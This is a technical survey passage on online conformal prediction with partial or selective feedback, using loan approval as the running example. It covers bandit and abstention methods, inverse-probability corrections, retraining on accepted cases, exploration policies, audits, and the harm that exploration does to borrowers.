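Yang and colleagues derive coverage from regret with a lemma, but the lemma's remainder term contains the excess miss rate that the lemma is supposed to bound. A direct argument works better. One of the arms is the vacuous set, whose loss is about 0.19 in every round. A learner with miss rate m has an average loss of about 0.19 + 0.72m per round, so its average regret is at least about 0.72m. If average regret goes to zero, the miss rate must too. The method therefore guarantees coverage in the long run, but the loss pushes coverage towards 100% rather than 90%.

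Gollapudi and colleagues object to the size penalty for a related reason. Earlier results show that no online method can guarantee both coverage and nearly optimal set sizes on every sequence. In their view, Yang and colleagues avoid this limit by combining misses and set size into one loss and making the size term negligible, so the theorem gives no separate guarantee on size.

The experiments ran for 50,000 rounds, too few for this drift to dominate. On ImageNet, with 200 thresholds and an 85% target, coverage approached the target even when the scoring function changed over time, while the method of Ge and colleagues became more and more conservative. On the aircraft-noise data, both methods covered more than the target when the population was stable, and the bandit method's sets were larger. In both experiments, the multivalid method, which saw every label, produced the smallest sets.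 The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results, because with 200 thresholds and 50,000 rounds, a single term of the regret bound allows a miss rate of about 60%.

### Boundary actions

Gollapudi and colleagues aim for coverage on every sequence and small sets when the population is stable. Their forecaster observes whether the issued set contained the true label and the set's loss, for example the number of labels it contained. It maintains a running value λ, which acts as the penalty for a miss.

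1. If λ is at or above a ceiling Λ, issue the full set. If λ is at or below 0, issue the empty set.
2. Otherwise, issue the set with the lowest estimated cost minus λ times its estimated chance of a hit. Both estimates are optimistic, so the forecaster tries sets it knows little about.
3. Raise λ by η(1 − α) after a miss and lower it by ηα after a hit.

The update rule is the one from adaptive conformal inference, but it adjusts a Lagrange multiplier instead of a threshold. The same telescoping argument shows that coverage over any L consecutive rounds is within (Λ + 2η)/(ηL) of the target.

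Most bandit algorithms with constraints would cap λ at Λ, but then a miss at the cap doesn't raise λ, so the telescoping sum no longer counts it. Gollapudi and colleagues show the harm this does on CIFAR-100, a 100-label image dataset, using sets of the top 0, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 labels and an 80% coverage target. They ordered the images so that the true label was at first always in the top five and later always ranked 80th or lower. The capped algorithm kept choosing five labels long after the change because those sets had contained the true label so often before it. The uncapped algorithm soon returned to 80% coverage.

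In that second phase, though, only the full 100-label set contained the true label. The algorithm met its target by mixing full sets with sets that were certain to miss, which amounts to the full-or-empty strategy. No better option existed on this sequence. The algorithm can also mix full sets with much smaller ones when other options exist, because its efficiency guarantee compares it with the mixture of sets that meets the target with the fewest labels on average. Suppose three labels cover 70% of cases, and a fixed threshold needs 80 labels to cover 90%. Issuing the three-label set a third of the time and all 100 labels otherwise also covers 90%, with an average of about 68 labels.

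When cases are independent draws, the excess cost over T rounds is of order √(nT), up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of sets to choose from. Tracking cost weakens the coverage guarantee. With a 90% target, a cost of 1 for the full set, and the suggested settings for 10,000 rounds, coverage over the whole run can miss the target by 10 percentage points. Adaptive conformal inference with a step of 0.05 would miss it by at most 0.2 points.

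### Outcomes that appear only after a decision

In all these methods, the forecaster learns whenever its prediction set misses the true label. A lender that rejects an applicant doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid, so it can't update its threshold. If it skips that round, the telescoping sum includes only approved loans, and the coverage guarantee applies only to those loans.

Under the payslip rule, applicants without payslips make up 80% of group B but hold only 20% of its loans. Suppose again that their errors are always larger. Updating on approved loans brings the miss rate on those loans to 10%. All the misses come from applicants without payslips, so half of their loans are misses. Coverage in group B settles at 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%, while the lender's records show 90%.

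The problem is worse if the set influences the decision. Suppose the lender approves an applicant only if the whole interval lies above some minimum repayment. A few misses widen the intervals, which leads to rejections. Rejected applicants produce no outcomes, so the threshold can stay too high indefinitely.

If the lender knows the probability p_t that it will see each outcome, and p_t is never zero, it can correct the update by dividing by that probability:

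q_{t+1} = q_t + η · (D_t / p_t) · (M_t − α),

where D_t is 1 if the outcome appears and 0 otherwise. Given the applicant's features and the history so far, D_t has mean p_t. If approval is also independent of the outcome (ignorability), the average change in the threshold is η(M_t − α), exactly as if every outcome were visible. Telescoping now gives

miss rate − α = (q_{T+1} − q_1)/(ηT) − (1/T) · Σ (D_t/p_t − 1)(M_t − α).

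The last term is noise with mean zero, and each round adds a variance of (1/p_t − 1)(M_t − α)² to the sum. When about 10% of sets miss, (M_t − α)² averages 0.09. With a 2% chance of approval, the variance per round is 49 × 0.09 ≈ 4.4. After 1,000 applicants, the noise in the miss rate has a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Under the payslip rule, the standard deviation would be about 12 points.

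Small probabilities also make the threshold jump. With η = 0.05 and p = 0.02, one recorded miss raises the threshold by 2.25, more than the entire range of scores. Each recorded hit lowers it by only 0.25, so the sets stay vacuous until at least five recorded hits follow, which takes about 250 applicants. A step of 0.001 restores the original changes of 0.045 and 0.005 on approved loans. But the expected miss rate can then exceed the target by up to 945 divided by the number of applicants, so keeping the excess within 10 points takes 9,450 applicants in group B instead of 189.

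Existing work studies this correction under the name "intermittent feedback". *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a version that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which the outcome appears with a known probability that may depend on the past. In *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) add prior knowledge to the updates while keeping long-run coverage and low regret. Skalse and colleagues let the forecaster set the probability of requesting a label, divide by that probability, and prove that expected coverage falls short of the target by at most O(T^(−1/3)).

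*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) lists three ways outcomes are revealed in recent work: intermittently, through an expert's intervention, or only when the prediction set contains them. Lending fits the intermittent case only if loans are approved at random, with known, positive probabilities that don't depend on hidden factors.

### One guess at a time

Wang and Qiao use the same division when the learner guesses a single label and finds out only whether the guess was right. They keep a separate threshold for each class. If the learner guesses "fox" with probability 0.1 and is right, it knows the true label and updates the fox threshold, dividing the step by 0.1 to make it 10 times larger. After a wrong guess it changes no threshold. Foxes it failed to recognize are missing from the updates, but the larger steps make up for them on average. The same weights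 let it train the model without bias.

Their theorem bounds the coverage error for each class, and guessing widens the bound. With ten labels, uniform guessing and 95% confidence, the noise terms alone allow an error of about 39 percentage points after 1,000 cases of a class. A learner that guesses each label in proportion to its true probability needs fewer cases for common classes. In experiments on three image collections, coverage in every class approached the 95% target over about 6,000 batches of 256 images.

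This is a guarantee for groups, but the groups are outcomes, not kinds of applicant.

### Answering or abstaining

An assistant that may decline to answer has a problem much closer to the lender's. The user can mark an answer right or wrong, but if the assistant says "I don't know", nobody finds out whether its answer would have been right. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) want a language model's error rate on the questions it answers to stay below α for any sequence of questions.

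1. The model drafts an answer and computes a confidence score. The learner draws a confidence threshold from a weighted list, and the model answers if its score reaches the threshold.
2. If it answers, the user's mark reveals the loss of every threshold that would also have allowed the answer. If it abstains, the learner knows the loss of every threshold that would also have led it to abstain.
3. The learner divides each loss it knows by the total probability of the thresholds that would have revealed it, plus a small constant that limits the variance. It then lowers the weights of thresholds with high losses.

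The loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and α for an abstention, apart from a small additional penalty for abstaining. The risk guarantee follows from comparing the learner with a threshold that always abstains, which has a loss of α per question. If average regret is close to zero, the share of all questions answered wrongly plus α times the share declined is at most about α, so the share answered wrongly is at most about α times the share answered.

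With 1,000 thresholds, 30,000 questions and 95% confidence, the theorem bounds the error rate at about 7.5 percentage points above the target if the model answers everything, and about 14 points above if it answers half. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a 10% target, the error rate fell to about 11%, compared with 19% without abstention. In most of the experiments, a smaller language model marked the answers. Its marks agreed with people's about 92% of the time on a sample of answers to one question set.

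Lee and colleagues also report error rates by question type. They mixed TriviaQA with the harder Natural Questions in streams of 60,000 questions, with a target error rate of 10%. When Natural Questions made up a fifth of the stream, the overall error rate for GPT-5.4 was at most 7.2%. But across the mixtures and the two models they tested, the error rate was roughly 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. A user who asked only the harder questions would have seen up to about twice the target error rate, even though the stream met the target overall.

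### Running the methods group by group

| Method | Feedback | Cases | Guarantee applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference, one threshold per group | Hit or miss | Any sequence | Each group, without overlap |
| Ramalingam and colleagues | Hit or miss | Any sequence | Each group, with overlap |
| Ge and colleagues | Semi-bandit | Independent draws | The whole population, in every round |
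| Yang and colleagues | Semi-bandit | Any sequence | The whole stream |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | Hit or miss, and the set's cost | Any sequence | The whole stream |
| Wang and Qiao | Whether one guess was right | Independent draws | Each class of outcome |
| Lee and colleagues (abstention) | Whether a given answer was right | Any sequence | All answered questions together |

None of the five methods designed for partial feedback comes with a guarantee for groups of applicants. A forecaster can still get such a guarantee by running a separate copy of a method in each group, provided the groups don't overlap. Each copy then learns only from its own group's rounds.

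In the method of Ge and colleagues, the prediction set stays vacuous as long as the margin √(ln T / t) exceeds α, because no finite threshold can then pass the test in step 4. With a horizon of T = 10,000 rounds and a 90% coverage target (α = 0.1), this lasts until t = ln(10,000)/0.1², or about 921 rounds. With a 95% target, it lasts about 3,700 rounds.

These counts include only the group's own rounds. If B is a tenth of the population, about 9,200 people must arrive before anyone in B gets an informative set. A lender that expects only 1,000 applicants from B could plan for that horizon, but the first 691 of them would still get vacuous sets. Later sets remain cautious because the margin is still 3 points at the end of a run of 10,000, so the method aims for about 93% coverage.

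The method needs 921 rounds, compared with nine for split conformal prediction, because its guarantee holds in every round at once with very high probability. Under the 2% lottery, the lender could run this method on B's approved loans, since they are a random sample of the group. It would need about 46,000 applicants from B to produce 921 loans.

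## Collecting the missing outcomes

A lender that runs a 2% lottery in group B eventually gets the outcomes it needs, even if that takes tens of thousands of applicants. If it approves by a fixed rule instead, it may never get them, because it keeps refusing the same kinds of people and its records grow only where it already had data. Retraining the model on those records can make the model worse.

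### Retraining on accepted cases

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study models whose use changes the population, as when lending to people who are unlikely to repay lowers their credit scores. They show that retraining on accepted cases alone can end as far as possible from the right model. Their example works even when the population never changes:

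1. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have a feature x equal to −1, and the rest have x = 1.
2. The model has one parameter θ, which can be anything from 0 to 5 (the upper limit is arbitrary). It predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender approves applicants for whom θx is at least 0.
3. If the lender could train on everyone, it would choose θ = 0, which gives each applicant a 50% chance. A larger θ improves the prediction for one applicant in ten and worsens it for the other nine.
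4. If the lender starts with any θ above 0, it approves only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so the larger θ is, the better the model fits the records. Retraining picks θ = 5.
5. The next round produces the same kind of records, and θ stays at 5.

The retrained model gives 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. Its average log loss is 0.007 on the records and 4.5 over all applicants, compared with 0.69 for θ = 0.

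Prediction sets fail in the same way. Let the score be one minus the predicted probability of the outcome. Every approved loan then scores 0.007, which becomes the threshold. For a rejected applicant, "default" scores 0.007 and "repay" scores 0.993, so the set contains only "default". Coverage is 100% in the records, but true coverage is 10%.

### A worst-case remedy

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to train on all applicants, using the actual loss for accepted cases and a pessimistic one for rejected cases. It requires a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each rejected applicant's probability of repaying. The pessimistic loss is

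(loss if they default) + ln(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)),

where Δ is the loss if they repay minus the loss if they default. This is a smooth upper bound on the expected loss at the worse of the two limits.

In the two-point example, a lender that knows nothing about the rejected applicants sets l = 0 and u = 1. Minimizing the combined loss then gives θ ≈ 0.105 instead of 5, and the fitted model gives the rejected majority a 47% chance of repaying. This is close to the right model's 50%, but their score is still below zero, so the lender keeps rejecting them and never sees their outcomes.

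Valdrighi and colleagues prove that each retraining step stays within a bounded distance of the step that full labels would give. The bound shrinks as the lender rejects fewer people or narrows the limits. They don't prove that the procedure converges.

To narrow the limits, they assume that the probability of repaying changes by at most L per unit of distance between applicants' features. The same reasoning works for coverage. If coverage is 90% at a credit score of 650 and changes by at most 0.1 percentage points per point of score, coverage at 550 is between 80% and 100%.

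They tested the remedy on 100,000 simulated applicants, with scores and repayment rates taken from US credit data. Over 400 rounds of retraining, scores rose or fell in response to the model, which was also penalized for treating Black and white applicants differently. With L known, the average limits for rejected applicants narrowed to 16% and 24%. The remedy's loss nearly matched that of a model trained on every label, and ended closer to it than the loss of any competing method. Pooling three rounds of accepted cases worked almost exactly as badly as using one. A doubly robust method diverged, probably because a cut-off leaves some applicants with no chance of approval.

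L can't be estimated from accepted cases alone, so the researchers also simulated accepting 2,000 applicants at random and estimated L from them. Their estimate was 0.287, while the true value was 0.15. Performance fell only slightly, but the final model's distance from the full-label solution rose from 0.21 to 0.36. So without expert knowledge of L, even this remedy needs some outcomes from people the lender would normally reject.

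### Policies that explore

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) makes a case for deliberately approving such people. It simulates a bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid. The bank approves applicants above an initial credit-score cut-off, fits a model to their repayments and uses the model to make later decisions. When the initial cut-off was 650 or more, those later decisions were nearly useless, however much data the bank collected. The paper also proves that a sequence of fixed rules that starts too strict will usually stay too strict if the learning algorithm changes its rule only after errors on its training data.

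Kilbertus and colleagues propose an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. If the bank weights each outcome by one over that chance, it can get as close as it likes to the best rule. The bank could explore by lottery or by approving every hundredth applicant. They prefer to approve everyone who is predicted to repay and explore only among the rest, since refusing people who are likely to repay would be wasteful.

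Later papers address how much to explore. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) ignores applicants' features to find the best balance between losses during learning and later gains. According to Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis's *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024), Wei's 2021 paper used dynamic programming to find an approval threshold that strikes this balance.

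Keswani and colleagues add a cap on the share of approvals that turn out badly. Suppose the cap is 15%, and the lender makes 1,000 loans to familiar kinds of applicants, of which 7.5% default. It can then make 1,000 × (0.15 − 0.075)/(1 − 0.15), or about 88, exploratory loans. Even if all 88 default, the lender has 163 defaults among 1,088 loans, or 15%. The lender picks the 88 at random and can favour groups it has rarely observed. If it records the selection probabilities, it can use them later as logging probabilities.

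Keswani and colleagues tested this on census data for about 251,000 Californians, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for repayment. Each good approval earned 200 and each bad one cost 500.

| Method | Average revenue per round | Share of bad approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on every label (unattainable in practice) | 75,700 | 14% |
| Keswani and colleagues, four versions | 71,500 to 74,700 | 15% |
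| No exploration | 71,100 | 14% |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | 44,900 | 12% |

Two other exploring methods lost money. The capped method's standard errors are about 12,000, so the first three rows are hard to tell apart, but capped exploration wasn't obviously expensive. On a smaller German credit dataset, the method of Kilbertus and colleagues earned as much as a model trained on every label, but 24% of its approvals were bad. Neither test measured the coverage of prediction sets.

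Selective labels also make it hard to test an exploring policy on old records. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) uses a firm's past applications to evaluate an exploring algorithm for choosing whom to interview, but those records include interview outcomes only for the people the firm interviewed. According to the paper, the ideal test would assign screening methods at random.

### Four sources of labels

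| Source | What it identifies | Main cost | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum approval probability in every group | Coverage in the whole group | Losses on extra loans | The lender, and borrowers who default |
| Lottery near the cut-off | Coverage near the cut-off | Smaller losses per loan | The lender, borrowers who default, and anyone above the cut-off who loses the lottery |
| Audit of existing outcomes | Coverage among audited cases, or among all hidden cases if the audit is random | Tracing records | The auditor, and people whose privacy suffers |
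| Proxy outcomes | Agreement with the proxy | Little money, but errors of unknown size | Applicants whom the proxy misjudges |

**Approval floors.** If the lender approves at least 10% of group B by lottery, it expects about 100 labels from its 1,000 applicants instead of 20. The other 80 come from loans that the old policy would have refused. If those borrowers repay an average of $7,000 on a $10,000 loan, the extra loans cost the lender $240,000, or $3,000 per additional label. The weight of each loan in B falls from 50 to 10. The lender can now certify 90% coverage with 95% confidence if fresh loans show at most four misses in 100. With only 20 loans, it couldn't do so even if there were no misses.

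The floor has to apply to every kind of applicant in the group. The lender could also reach 10% by approving half of the 200 applicants with payslips and nobody else, but it would then learn nothing about the other 800.

A lottery among applicants just below the cut-off should cost less per loan, because the lender almost approved them. Suppose 100 applicants in B are within 20 points below the cut-off and the lender approves half of them by lottery. The resulting labels, about 50, support a guarantee only for those 100 people, not for applicants with lower scores.

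*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a fairness condition for such lotteries, with research grants as the main example. The funder has a range of plausible quality for each proposal, and it never funds one proposal while rejecting another whose whole range is higher. If enough other proposals have ranges entirely above a given proposal's range, that proposal has no chance of selection, so overlap fails for it. With a limited number of loans, a lender can't always satisfy this condition and also give every applicant a minimum chance of approval.

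Chen and colleagues use differences in leniency between loan officers. These differences can also provide labels without a new lottery, but not for applicants whom every officer refuses.

**Audits.** An audit can recover outcomes that exist but that the decision-maker didn't record. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, gives the example of a hospital that has to link records to find out what happened to patients who later received care elsewhere. A lender that sold some of its loans could ask the buyer how they were repaid. An audit doesn't subject anyone to a new decision, but it can't recover outcomes that never occurred, such as repayments by someone who never got a loan.

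**Proxies.** De-Arteaga and colleagues use consistent expert refusals as labels. In their experiments, they recorded the refusal as the outcome for each case with less than a 5% estimated chance of being screened in. This made little difference on real records of 47,305 children referred to a child-maltreatment hotline, because the model predicted few refusals with that much confidence.

The effect would be large in group B, where every applicant has a 2% chance of approval, so all 980 rejected applicants would count as defaulters, whether the lender refused them for good reasons or out of prejudice. Coverage computed from these labels would mostly measure agreement with the lender's refusals. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared expert biases to future work. Repayments to other lenders would be better evidence, but those loans may have different terms, and applicants who found another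 loan may not resemble those who didn't. Comparing either proxy with a few randomly chosen real outcomes would show how far to trust it.

### Which hidden outcomes to reveal first

An auditor with a limited budget has to choose which cases to trace. Mansouri addresses this for tail risk, the average loss in the worst part of a population, such as the worst 5% of cases. If L is the loss, between 0 and 1, and β is the share of cases in the tail, then

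tail risk = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / β }.

The minimizing η is the loss at which the tail begins. Some outcomes are hidden, so the records determine only a range for the tail risk, which Mansouri computes as follows:

1. The outcome is 0 or 1, so both possible losses are known for every hidden case.
2. The outcome rate among observed cases with the same features, together with the sensitivity parameter Γ, gives a lowest and a highest probability for the hidden outcome.
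3. For the upper end of the range, give the more costly outcome its highest allowed probability. For the lower end, give it its lowest.
4. Combine these with the observed losses and minimize over η, separately for each end.

Subtracting a cut-off η from both losses never makes the smaller loss the larger one. The same assignment is therefore the worst at every η, so some population consistent with the records attains each end of the range. Every value in between is also possible.

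For example, suppose a model predicts a 20% chance for everyone and its loss is the squared error. Half the outcomes are visible, a third of those are 1, and Γ = 2. The average loss in the worst half of the population is then between 0.36 and 0.54.

Collecting more records of the same kind reduces only part of the uncertainty. In Mansouri's simulations, increasing the number of records from 1,000 to 100,000 cut the average width of a 95% certificate from 0.61 to 0.15, but the range caused by hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

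Hidden outcomes can also change which model looks best. Mansouri compared three models on 390,644 applications to the lending company LendingClub, of which 53,367 became loans with known outcomes. A model that gave defaults extra weight had the lowest tail risk on those loans, at 0.66, but the highest estimated tail risk over all applicants, at 0.81, even when Γ = 1. The estimate for all applicants relies heavily on extrapolation, because nearly half of them had credit scores below the minimum for any loan.

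To rank hidden cases for an audit, Mansouri computes the ambiguity that each would remove per unit of cost:

value = (highest − lowest allowed probability) × |d| / (β × cost of tracing the case),

where d is how much the loss above η changes when the outcome changes from 0 to 1. The auditor starts with the highest values and stops when the range is narrow enough. For a fixed model and a fixed η, Mansouri proves that this is the cheapest way to reach a given precision. The auditor can compute the ranking before seeing any hidden outcome.

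The main experiment used the 53,367 LendingClub loans with known outcomes. Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, making defaults more likely to be hidden, and then recovered about 16% of the hidden ones. The model was gradient boosting, the tail was the worst 5%, Γ was 3, and every label cost the same.

| Cases recovered first | Median share of ambiguity removed |
|---|---|
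| Highest value per unit cost | 61% |
| Random | 16% |
| Least likely to have a visible outcome | 9% |
| Highest predicted loss | 0% |
| Most uncertain prediction | 0% |
| Widest range of allowed probabilities | 0% |

Choosing the most uncertain predictions failed because a prediction near 50% has almost the same squared error whichever outcome occurs. When Mansouri retrained the model after each batch of labels, the median range ended at 0.035 with the value ranking and 0.067 with random recovery. The ranking gave slightly lower tail loss on held-out loans but slightly higher average loss.

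The comparison undervalues random recovery because it counts only the labels a random audit recovers and keeps the same limits for every other hidden case. An auditor can also use a random sample to learn about the cases it didn't trace. Here, 16% of the hidden outcomes is about 4,700 loans, enough to estimate the default rate among all hidden loans to within about 1.5 percentage points without assuming any Γ. Mansouri acknowledges that known random selection can identify more. The ranking is most useful when an auditor can't sample at random or can trace only a few cases.

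A poor model can also have a narrow range. A forecast of 50% for everyone has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the outcome, so its tail risk has no ambiguity, but its average loss is nearly twice that of the boosting models.

### Miscoverage within a group

Mansouri doesn't discuss prediction sets, but the method applies to them if the lender fixes its sets in advance. The loss is then binary, 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. If the sets miss 10% of cases, the worst 5% of cases are all misses, so tail risk is 1, just as it would be if they missed 50%. The lender should therefore average the loss over the whole group, which turns the range for tail risk into a range for the miss rate.

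The ranking also becomes simpler because a miss counts the same for everyone. The value of tracing a case in the group is the width of its allowed range of miss probabilities divided by the cost of tracing it. With Γ = 2, the width is 13 percentage points where observed coverage is 90% and 32 points where it is 60%. Tracing cases outside the group does not improve the group's guarantee.

The ranking's large gain over random tracing may not hold on other data. Suppose all the hidden outcomes in group B existed somewhere, and observed coverage was 95% for people with payslips and 60% for those without. The ranking would start with people without payslips. Tracing 16% of the hidden cases would then remove about 19% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% for random tracing, because most hidden cases belong to people without payslips. If coverage were the same for everyone in B, the ranking would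 do no better than random tracing. Its gain was large on the LendingClub data because a small share of the cases accounted for most of the ambiguity about the tail.

Small samples can also distort the ranking. Group B has only four loans to people without payslips. If the sets happened to cover all four, the estimated miss probability would be zero and, for any finite Γ, it would also have to be zero among hidden cases. The ranking would then assign no value to tracing the people the lender knows least about. Using an upper confidence limit for the miss probability instead of the estimate would avoid this.

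### Harm to the people explored on

Exploration can hurt the people it collects information about. If 30 of the 80 extra borrowers in group B default, 30 people have debts and damaged credit records partly because the lender wanted evidence for a guarantee. The other 50 repay loans that the old policy would have refused them, so refusing loans also does harm. In bail decisions, a release can harm third parties who gain nothing from it. Kilbertus and colleagues call full randomization, such as releasing defendants by coin flip, unacceptable or unethical in practice, and say that criminal justice needs a broader debate about random decisions. An untested action on a machine or a network can damage it and harm everyone who relies on it.

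Keswani and colleagues' cap addresses only part of this objection. It limits the overall share of bad approvals, so the lender can meet it even if most of the defaults from exploration fall in one group. That is more likely when the lender directs exploration towards rarely observed groups. Valdrighi and colleagues leave for future work the social harm of using worse models to gather data.

A smaller floor mostly spreads the same harm over a longer period. For example, a 10% floor over 1,000 applicants and a 4% floor over 2,500 both produce 100 loans. The longer period does let the lender stop early if the first outcomes are enough to answer the question, provided it uses a statistical method that allows repeated looks at the data. Smaller loans would reduce the harm to each borrower, but the lender would learn only how people repay small loans.

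Another reply is to audit first and explore only if existing outcomes don't suffice. This is hard to object to when such outcomes exist, though audits can also harm people if they expose financial or medical records. Mansouri recommends appropriate consent or authorization, limits on how much data auditors collect and keep, and attention to which groups bear the burden. People who consent may differ from those who don't, so without further assumptions the guarantee applies only to people who would consent.

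The lender can also withdraw the guarantee for group B and say so, or issue vacuous sets for that group. Nobody is then given a risky loan to gather evidence, but people in B who would have repaid are still refused, and the lender collects no evidence that could change this. Withdrawal seems right when a mistake is irreversible or harms third parties, as can happen in bail decisions. For small loans to people who asked for them, a temporary floor with a fixed limit on losses is easier to defend.
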